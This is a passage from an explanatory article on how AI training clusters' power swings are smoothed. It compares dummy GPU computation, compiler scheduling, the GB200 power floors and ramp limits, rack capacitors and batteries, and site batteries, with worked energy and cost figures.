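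Meta avoided the problem by running its dummy program all the time. Ardestani and colleagues write that a program triggered by events in the training job would have required substantial changes to PyTorch, and that Meta's power readings were too slow to trigger it. The program sends a constant stream of instructions to the tensor cores. It uses only numbers held in registers, the small stores beside the arithmetic units, so it takes up no GPU memory. It also times its own instructions. If they take longer than usual, training is probably using the same part of the chip, so the program yields that part to training.

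Meta's program can make a GB200 draw nearly 800 watts, and it slows training by less than 3%. Ardestani and colleagues report that it completely removed the power pulses on a training cluster the size of a whole data center region. If 800 watts is a waiting GPU's total draw, the power of a GPU running at Meta's limit of 1,020 watts would still drop by 220 watts when it waits. If the 800 watts are added to its usual waiting draw, almost no drop would remain, which fits the reported result better.

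Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes another way to detect the gaps. Oracle's program repeatedly sends the GPU a tiny task and times it. The task finishes almost at once if the GPU is idle but is delayed if the GPU is busy. Single measurements are noisy, so the program averages them in batches. In Oracle's example, a batch has 100 tasks and the program waits at most 25 microseconds for each, so a batch takes at most 2.5 milliseconds. The program can then react to a change in about 5 milliseconds. In the published test, power stayed fairly steady while an artificial workload stopped and started. Oracle calls the slowdown minimal but gives no figure.

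Meta's result is more informative than a flat power curve alone, which any extra load could produce by running during the dips. Meta's program yields the tensor cores when training needs them, so it could fill the dips only if training wasn't using those circuits. The small slowdown confirms that the two rarely competed.

Meta's result also makes other explanations less likely. The program changed what the GPUs did but not the network, cooling or power supplies. If any of those had caused much of the swing, pulses would have remained. And if GPUs drew more power while communicating, as Chaudhary and colleagues describe, dummy work during communication would have made the swing larger.

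Ardestani and colleagues show the result as a power curve but don't give a figure for how much of the swing remained, and Meta's usual rack sensors would miss very short dips. The test also can't show why all the GPUs run out of work at the same moment, because dummy computation fills a GPU's idle time whether or not other GPUs are idle too.

### The cost in electricity

Dummy computation uses electricity without producing anything. It uses more when the dips last longer or the operator fills them further. The table shows this for the worked example, in which an H100 draws 700 watts for 3 seconds and 140 watts for 0.4 seconds.

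| Lowest power, as a share of TDP | Remaining swing per GPU | Extra energy |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (no filling) | 560 W | None |
| 50% | 350 W | 3.9% |
| 65% | 245 W | 5.8% |
| 90% | 70 W | 9.1% |
| 100% | None | 10.4% |

Each extra watt of smoothing takes the same amount of energy, so filling the power dips partway is no more efficient than filling them completely. Shortening the dips helps more. If 90% of the communication overlaps with computation, the dips last only 0.1 seconds and filling them completely takes 2.6% more energy.

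Filling the dips completely would take about 11 megawatts around the clock for 100,000 GB200s whose power falls by the same proportion as in the table. That electricity would cost about $10 million a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the price Jensen and colleagues use.

The GPUs cost far more than the electricity for the dummy work. Jensen and colleagues put the price of a GB200 rack at about $3.7 million, or $5.1 billion for 100,000 GPUs. Choukse and colleagues give five years as a typical GPU lifetime, which makes the cost about $1 billion a year. A slowdown of just 1% would cost about as much as all the electricity for the dummy work. This explains why engineers work so hard to make the dummy program give way quickly to real work.

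Filling the dips doesn't require a larger grid connection either, because the connection already has to handle the peaks. The operator can afford the waste, but 11 megawatts is roughly what 9,000 average US homes use, and an off-grid site would have to burn more gas to produce it. Both are good reasons to look for remedies that avoid the waste.

### Changing when the work happens

Google took a different approach on its own AI chips, called TPUs. Its compiler, the software that turns a model into instructions for the chip, detects flags that mark synchronization points and spreads the activity of the chip's main computing blocks more evenly around them. Gan and Ranganathan report that this cut the swing in power by nearly half in a test on a realistic workload. Training slowed by less than 1%, and average power rose slightly. The temperature of the chip's hottest spot varied by about 10°C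 instead of 20°C.

The swing shrank when Google changed the chip's activity around synchronization points, which is good evidence that much of the swing arises there. The remaining half may have the same cause, because Google tuned the method to keep its overhead low, and a compiler can't give a chip useful work when the data it needs hasn't arrived.

Staggering the start of separate jobs tests how much their alignment contributes to the swings, because every GPU still does the same work. In calculations for *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing*, well-chosen start times cut the mean square of power fluctuations between 0.2 and 2 hertz by 74%, roughly halving their typical size. Jobs waited only 2.2 seconds on average to start.

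The result supports the explanation only weakly, because in a calculation the peaks and dips of different jobs necessarily cancel if they don't coincide. To reduce the swings, a site with a single large job would instead have to loosen the synchronization within that job, as asynchronous training does.

### Limits built into the GPU

NVIDIA built a form of gap filling into the GB200. The operator can set how fast a GPU's power may rise or fall, in watts per second, and a floor below which power may not drop during a job. The operator can also set how long the GPU stays at the floor after its work stops, before power starts to ramp down. The GPU's power controller applies these settings, so it can react very quickly, and a cloud company can set them without changing its customer's software.

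Choukse and colleagues tested a floor of 65% of TDP on GB200s, using an artificial load that alternated between high and low power. For a real training job, they simulated a 90% floor, which used 10.5% more energy, close to the 9.1% in the table above. The simulation is evidence of how much extra energy a floor uses, but not of why power fell, because a floor would have the same effect on a dip with any cause.

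Even at the highest floor, a GB200's power can still vary by about 20% of its thermal design power (TDP), because operators can't set the floor above 90% of TDP or the limit on short peaks below 110%. Choukse and colleagues give the example of a 100-megawatt job on a grid whose operator allows swings of only 10 megawatts. If all that power went to GPUs, their power use could still swing by 20 megawatts.

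The swing that reaches the grid would often be smaller than that, because the rack's power supplies normally absorb the brief peaks above TDP. The slower part of the swing, between the floor and TDP, is 10%, just within the limit in the example. An operator who needs a smaller swing could add a program like Firefly, which can fill the dips up to TDP.

Ramp limits are most useful when a job starts or ends. Suppose 100,000 H100s finish a job and the site has to reduce its demand by 63 megawatts at no more than 10 megawatts per minute. The GPUs would have to keep burning power for about six minutes, using 3.3 megawatt-hours worth about $330. A battery would need enough spare capacity to absorb all of that energy. Burning the energy is cheap if it happens rarely, but a large job that fails dozens of times a day would have to burn energy this way much more often.

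Sources disagree about how long the GB200's smoothing feature lasts. Choukse and colleagues, who include NVIDIA engineers, write that heavy use wears it out and that the chip has a counter that tracks the wear. They call the expected lifespan reasonable compared with a GPU's typical five years. Oracle says the feature lasts one to two years, depending on use, and is not a practical long-term solution. Neither publishes test data. The two statements may be about different amounts of use, because the feature's life depends on how often it runs and how much extra energy it burns.

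### Energy storage in the rack

The power supplies in NVIDIA's GB300 racks leave the GPUs' work unchanged. They contain capacitors that charge when the GPUs' power falls and discharge when it rises. The capacitors fill about half of each power supply and store 65 joules per GPU. If a GPU's power drops by 1 kilowatt, they can absorb the difference for

65 joules / 1,000 watts = 0.065 seconds

or 65 milliseconds. Jensen and colleagues similarly say that the GB300's storage handles changes of up to about 60 milliseconds. A 1-kilowatt dip that lasts 0.4 seconds takes 400 joules, six times what the capacitors hold.

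Yet NVIDIA measured a 30% lower peak on the grid side when it trained a Megatron language model with the new power supplies, and most of the rapid fluctuations disappeared. The cycles in that test were probably short. Storage can't bring the peak below the average, so average power must have been at most 70% of the original peak. If a GPU alternates between 1,200 and 240 watts and averages 70% of its peak, 65 joules of storage can smooth its power completely only if each cycle lasts less than about 0.3 seconds. Alternatively, brief spikes may have set the original peak, and the capacitors removed them.

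Large jobs with longer cycles would benefit less. In the worked example, even perfect storage would lower the peak by only 9%, from 700 watts to the average of 634. NVIDIA measured its 30% reduction on one job, and others may see much smaller reductions.

NVIDIA uses other methods for longer changes in power demand. When a job starts, the power supply's controller raises the GPUs' power limit gradually. When work stops, a "power burner" in the GPU keeps the GPU's power use steady in case the job resumes, then reduces it slowly. Santiago Grijalva, an electrical engineer at Georgia Tech, told Utility Dive that the technology was "a moderate big deal" but limited to NVIDIA's high-end systems.

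EasyRider, the Stanford design, covers longer dips with a battery. Jensen and colleagues compare the battery's role to that of the one in a hybrid car, which lets the engine change speed gradually while the car accelerates and brakes. A filter made of capacitors and inductors removes the fastest fluctuations, and the battery handles the rest. The battery's control circuit follows a simple rule:

rate of change of grid power = β · (rack power − grid power)

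With β set to 0.1 per second, grid power closes a tenth of the remaining gap each second. If a 10-kilowatt rack drops to 2 kilowatts, grid power at first falls by only 0.8 kilowatts per second, and it takes about 30 seconds to cover 95% of the distance. Meanwhile the battery absorbs

8 kilowatts / 0.1 per second = 80 kilojoules

or 22 watt-hours. The team's 10-kilowatt prototype has a battery of about 7.4 kilowatt-hours, so this takes up 0.3% of its capacity. Sensors and circuits in the rack control the battery directly, so smoothing doesn't depend on software or on messages from elsewhere in the data center.

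The team tested the prototype by powering a load that followed the power pattern Choukse and colleagues had recorded. Grid power never changed by more than 10% of the rack's rating per second, even when the job ended. Fluctuations faster than 2 hertz also stayed below the limit the team had set. According to the formula, a 0.4-hertz wave, the main rhythm of training, would shrink to 4% of its height. The 24.9-megawatt wave from 100,000 H100s would shrink to 1 megawatt.

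In another test, on an old server with two GPUs, EasyRider used 19% less energy than dummy computation. Much of that difference came from the extra time the dummy program took to warm up before a short job. In a weeks-long training run, the warm-up would hardly matter, and the saving would be closer to the energy used to fill the dips.

*Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) applies its filter design to a 40-megawatt power trace from training on H100s. When a fault stopped the job, unfiltered power fell at up to 194 megawatts per second. The filter limited the change to 2 megawatts per second. According to the paper, that may still be too fast for a 200-megawatt gas turbine, which may be able to change its output by only 0.5 megawatts per second.

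A lower β would slow the change further but require more storage. A β of 10% per minute, instead of 10% per second, would keep a 100-megawatt site within Alberta's limit of 10 megawatts per minute. The prototype's battery would then have to absorb 1.3 kilowatt-hours after the same drop, which it can do because the team made it larger than the tests required.

The prototype's main limitation is its size. A standard GB200 rack can draw 132 kilowatts, 13 times the prototype's rating, and the team did not try to make the hardware compact. The design is also better suited to future racks supplied with 400 or 800 volts of direct current than to the 48-volt racks that have been common until now. The prototype's parts cost $3,500, or 35 cents per watt. At that rate, equipping a GB200 rack would add a little over 1% to its price, not counting installation or the space the equipment takes up.

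### Batteries for a whole site

To smooth regular dips, a battery for a whole site needs a lot of power but very little energy capacity. In the worked example with 100,000 H100s, the battery has to absorb 49 megawatts during each dip, which takes about 25 Tesla Megapacks if each can handle 2 megawatts. It absorbs only 5.5 kilowatt-hours per dip, so the rest of its capacity is available for longer events.

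But the battery has to react quickly. Suppose its controller is 0.2 seconds late in a 0.4-second dip. The battery misses the first half of the dip, then keeps charging for 0.2 seconds after the GPUs have resumed. During that time the grid supplies 70 megawatts to the GPUs and another 49 to the battery, so the peak is much higher than without a battery. *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026), a study of such battery systems, calls the control design needed for high-performance smoothing an open challenge.

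*Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (You, Lou and Yang, 2026) proposes combining batteries with supercapacitors, which are capacitors with unusually large capacity. Supercapacitors react quickly but run out soon, while batteries hold more energy but are less suited to constant rapid changes. The controller therefore sends most of the fast part of each swing to the supercapacitors and the rest to the battery, and uses a prediction of the coming load to correct both. In a simulation of the northeastern US grid, the frequency swing at the worst-affected generator fell from 15.1 to 1.3 thousandths of a hertz.

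Jensen and colleagues point out that a site battery doesn't protect equipment between itself and the racks. The operator also has to buy enough capacity for the site's expected peak from the start. If the battery system fails, the whole site's swing reaches the grid, whereas a failed rack battery lets through only one rack's swing.

### How the remedies compare

| Remedy | Changes it can cover | Energy cost | What stays exposed |
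|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy computation | From a few milliseconds to as long as the program runs | About 10% to fill the dips in the worked example | The start of each dip, and any failure of the program |
| Google's compiler | Dips within an iteration | Small increase in average power | About half the swing, plus starts and stops |
| Staggered starts | Dips of separate jobs | None | Sites with one large job |
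| GB200 floor and ramp limits | From milliseconds to minutes | 10.5% in a simulation with a 90% floor | Up to about 20% of TDP |
| GB300 capacitors | About 65 milliseconds for a 1-kilowatt drop | Small losses | Longer dips, unless the GPU burns power |
| EasyRider | From milliseconds to about 30 seconds as tested | Small losses | Equipment inside the rack, and grids that need slower ramps |
| Site battery | From a fraction of a second to hours | Charging losses | Equipment between the battery and the chips |

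Storage would smooth a swing whatever its cause, so its success is little evidence of why GPUs run out of work. It does help show how long the dips last. If they all lasted only a few milliseconds, the capacitors in a power supply would be enough and nobody would need to add batteries.

Choukse and colleagues recommend using energy storage in the rack for regular dips and the GPUs' own limits for starts, stops and any dip that exhausts the storage. The GPUs would then need data on how full the storage is. The paper also proposes a backup system that detects power swings at dangerous frequencies and slows the job, or disconnects parts of it, if the other measures fail.

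### Why many sites still lack them

Many GPUs now in use are too old to support the newest remedies. NVIDIA introduced the power floor with the GB200, so H100 clusters need a different solution. Oracle describes hardware smoothing as expensive, slow to roll out and hard to test across a whole fleet. It chose software partly because software would run on its existing machines.

Software fixes have their own obstacles. Cloud customers usually control their GPUs directly, so a cloud company can't add a dummy program without their cooperation. Firefly also uses an NVIDIA feature that lets two programs share a GPU, and a fault in one can crash the other. On a job with 100,000 GPUs, a crash on any one of them could stop the whole run. Oracle has to recalibrate its program for different GPU models and drivers.

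Raggi (2026) warns in *Rethinking battery roles in AI data centres* that constantly using a site's existing backup batteries to smooth power swings can age them faster and leave less charge for an outage. Raggi works for Vertiv, which sells power equipment to data centers, but the concern is consistent with the early battery failures that Malik reported.

Operators may also have had little reason to pay for smoothing, since part of the damage falls on the grid and few rules have required it. Engineers also can't tell how much smoothing is enough unless utilities specify what the grid can tolerate. Gan and Ranganathan ask utilities for a standard definition of acceptable fluctuations, and Choukse and colleagues ask them to share their ramp limits and resonant frequencies. The rules are starting to change, and Jensen and colleagues write that in some areas, new data centers may not get approval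 unless their operators accept strict ramp limits.

Suppliers were offering more products by late 2026. Canary Media's *A new class of batteries helps data centers play nicely* covers the startup ON.Energy, whose battery system is meant to protect data centers from grid disturbances and the grid from data centers. Fluence's *Vera Rubin DSX AI Factory Reference Design* lists "AI load smoothing" among the uses of the company's batteries at sites with NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs. In *Spiky AI Loads Are Forcing a Rethink of Data Center Power* (Larson, 2026), Brad Witter of the generator maker Generac argues for batteries with grid-forming inverters, which set their own voltage and frequency instead of following the grid's. All three companies sell what they recommend. Tesla's comparison of a generator with and without a battery is better evidence because it measured the effect on a real training load.

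The 720 Megapack batteries that Canary Media reported at xAI's Memphis hub may not be mainly for smoothing power swings. They could also let the site disconnect for four hours when the Tennessee Valley Authority, the regional power supplier, asks it to reduce demand. Novaknown's *AI’s Battery Backup Still Leaves Your Air With 69 Gas Turbines* (2026) notes that neither Tesla nor SpaceX's AI division had confirmed the number of batteries or published the system's specifications.
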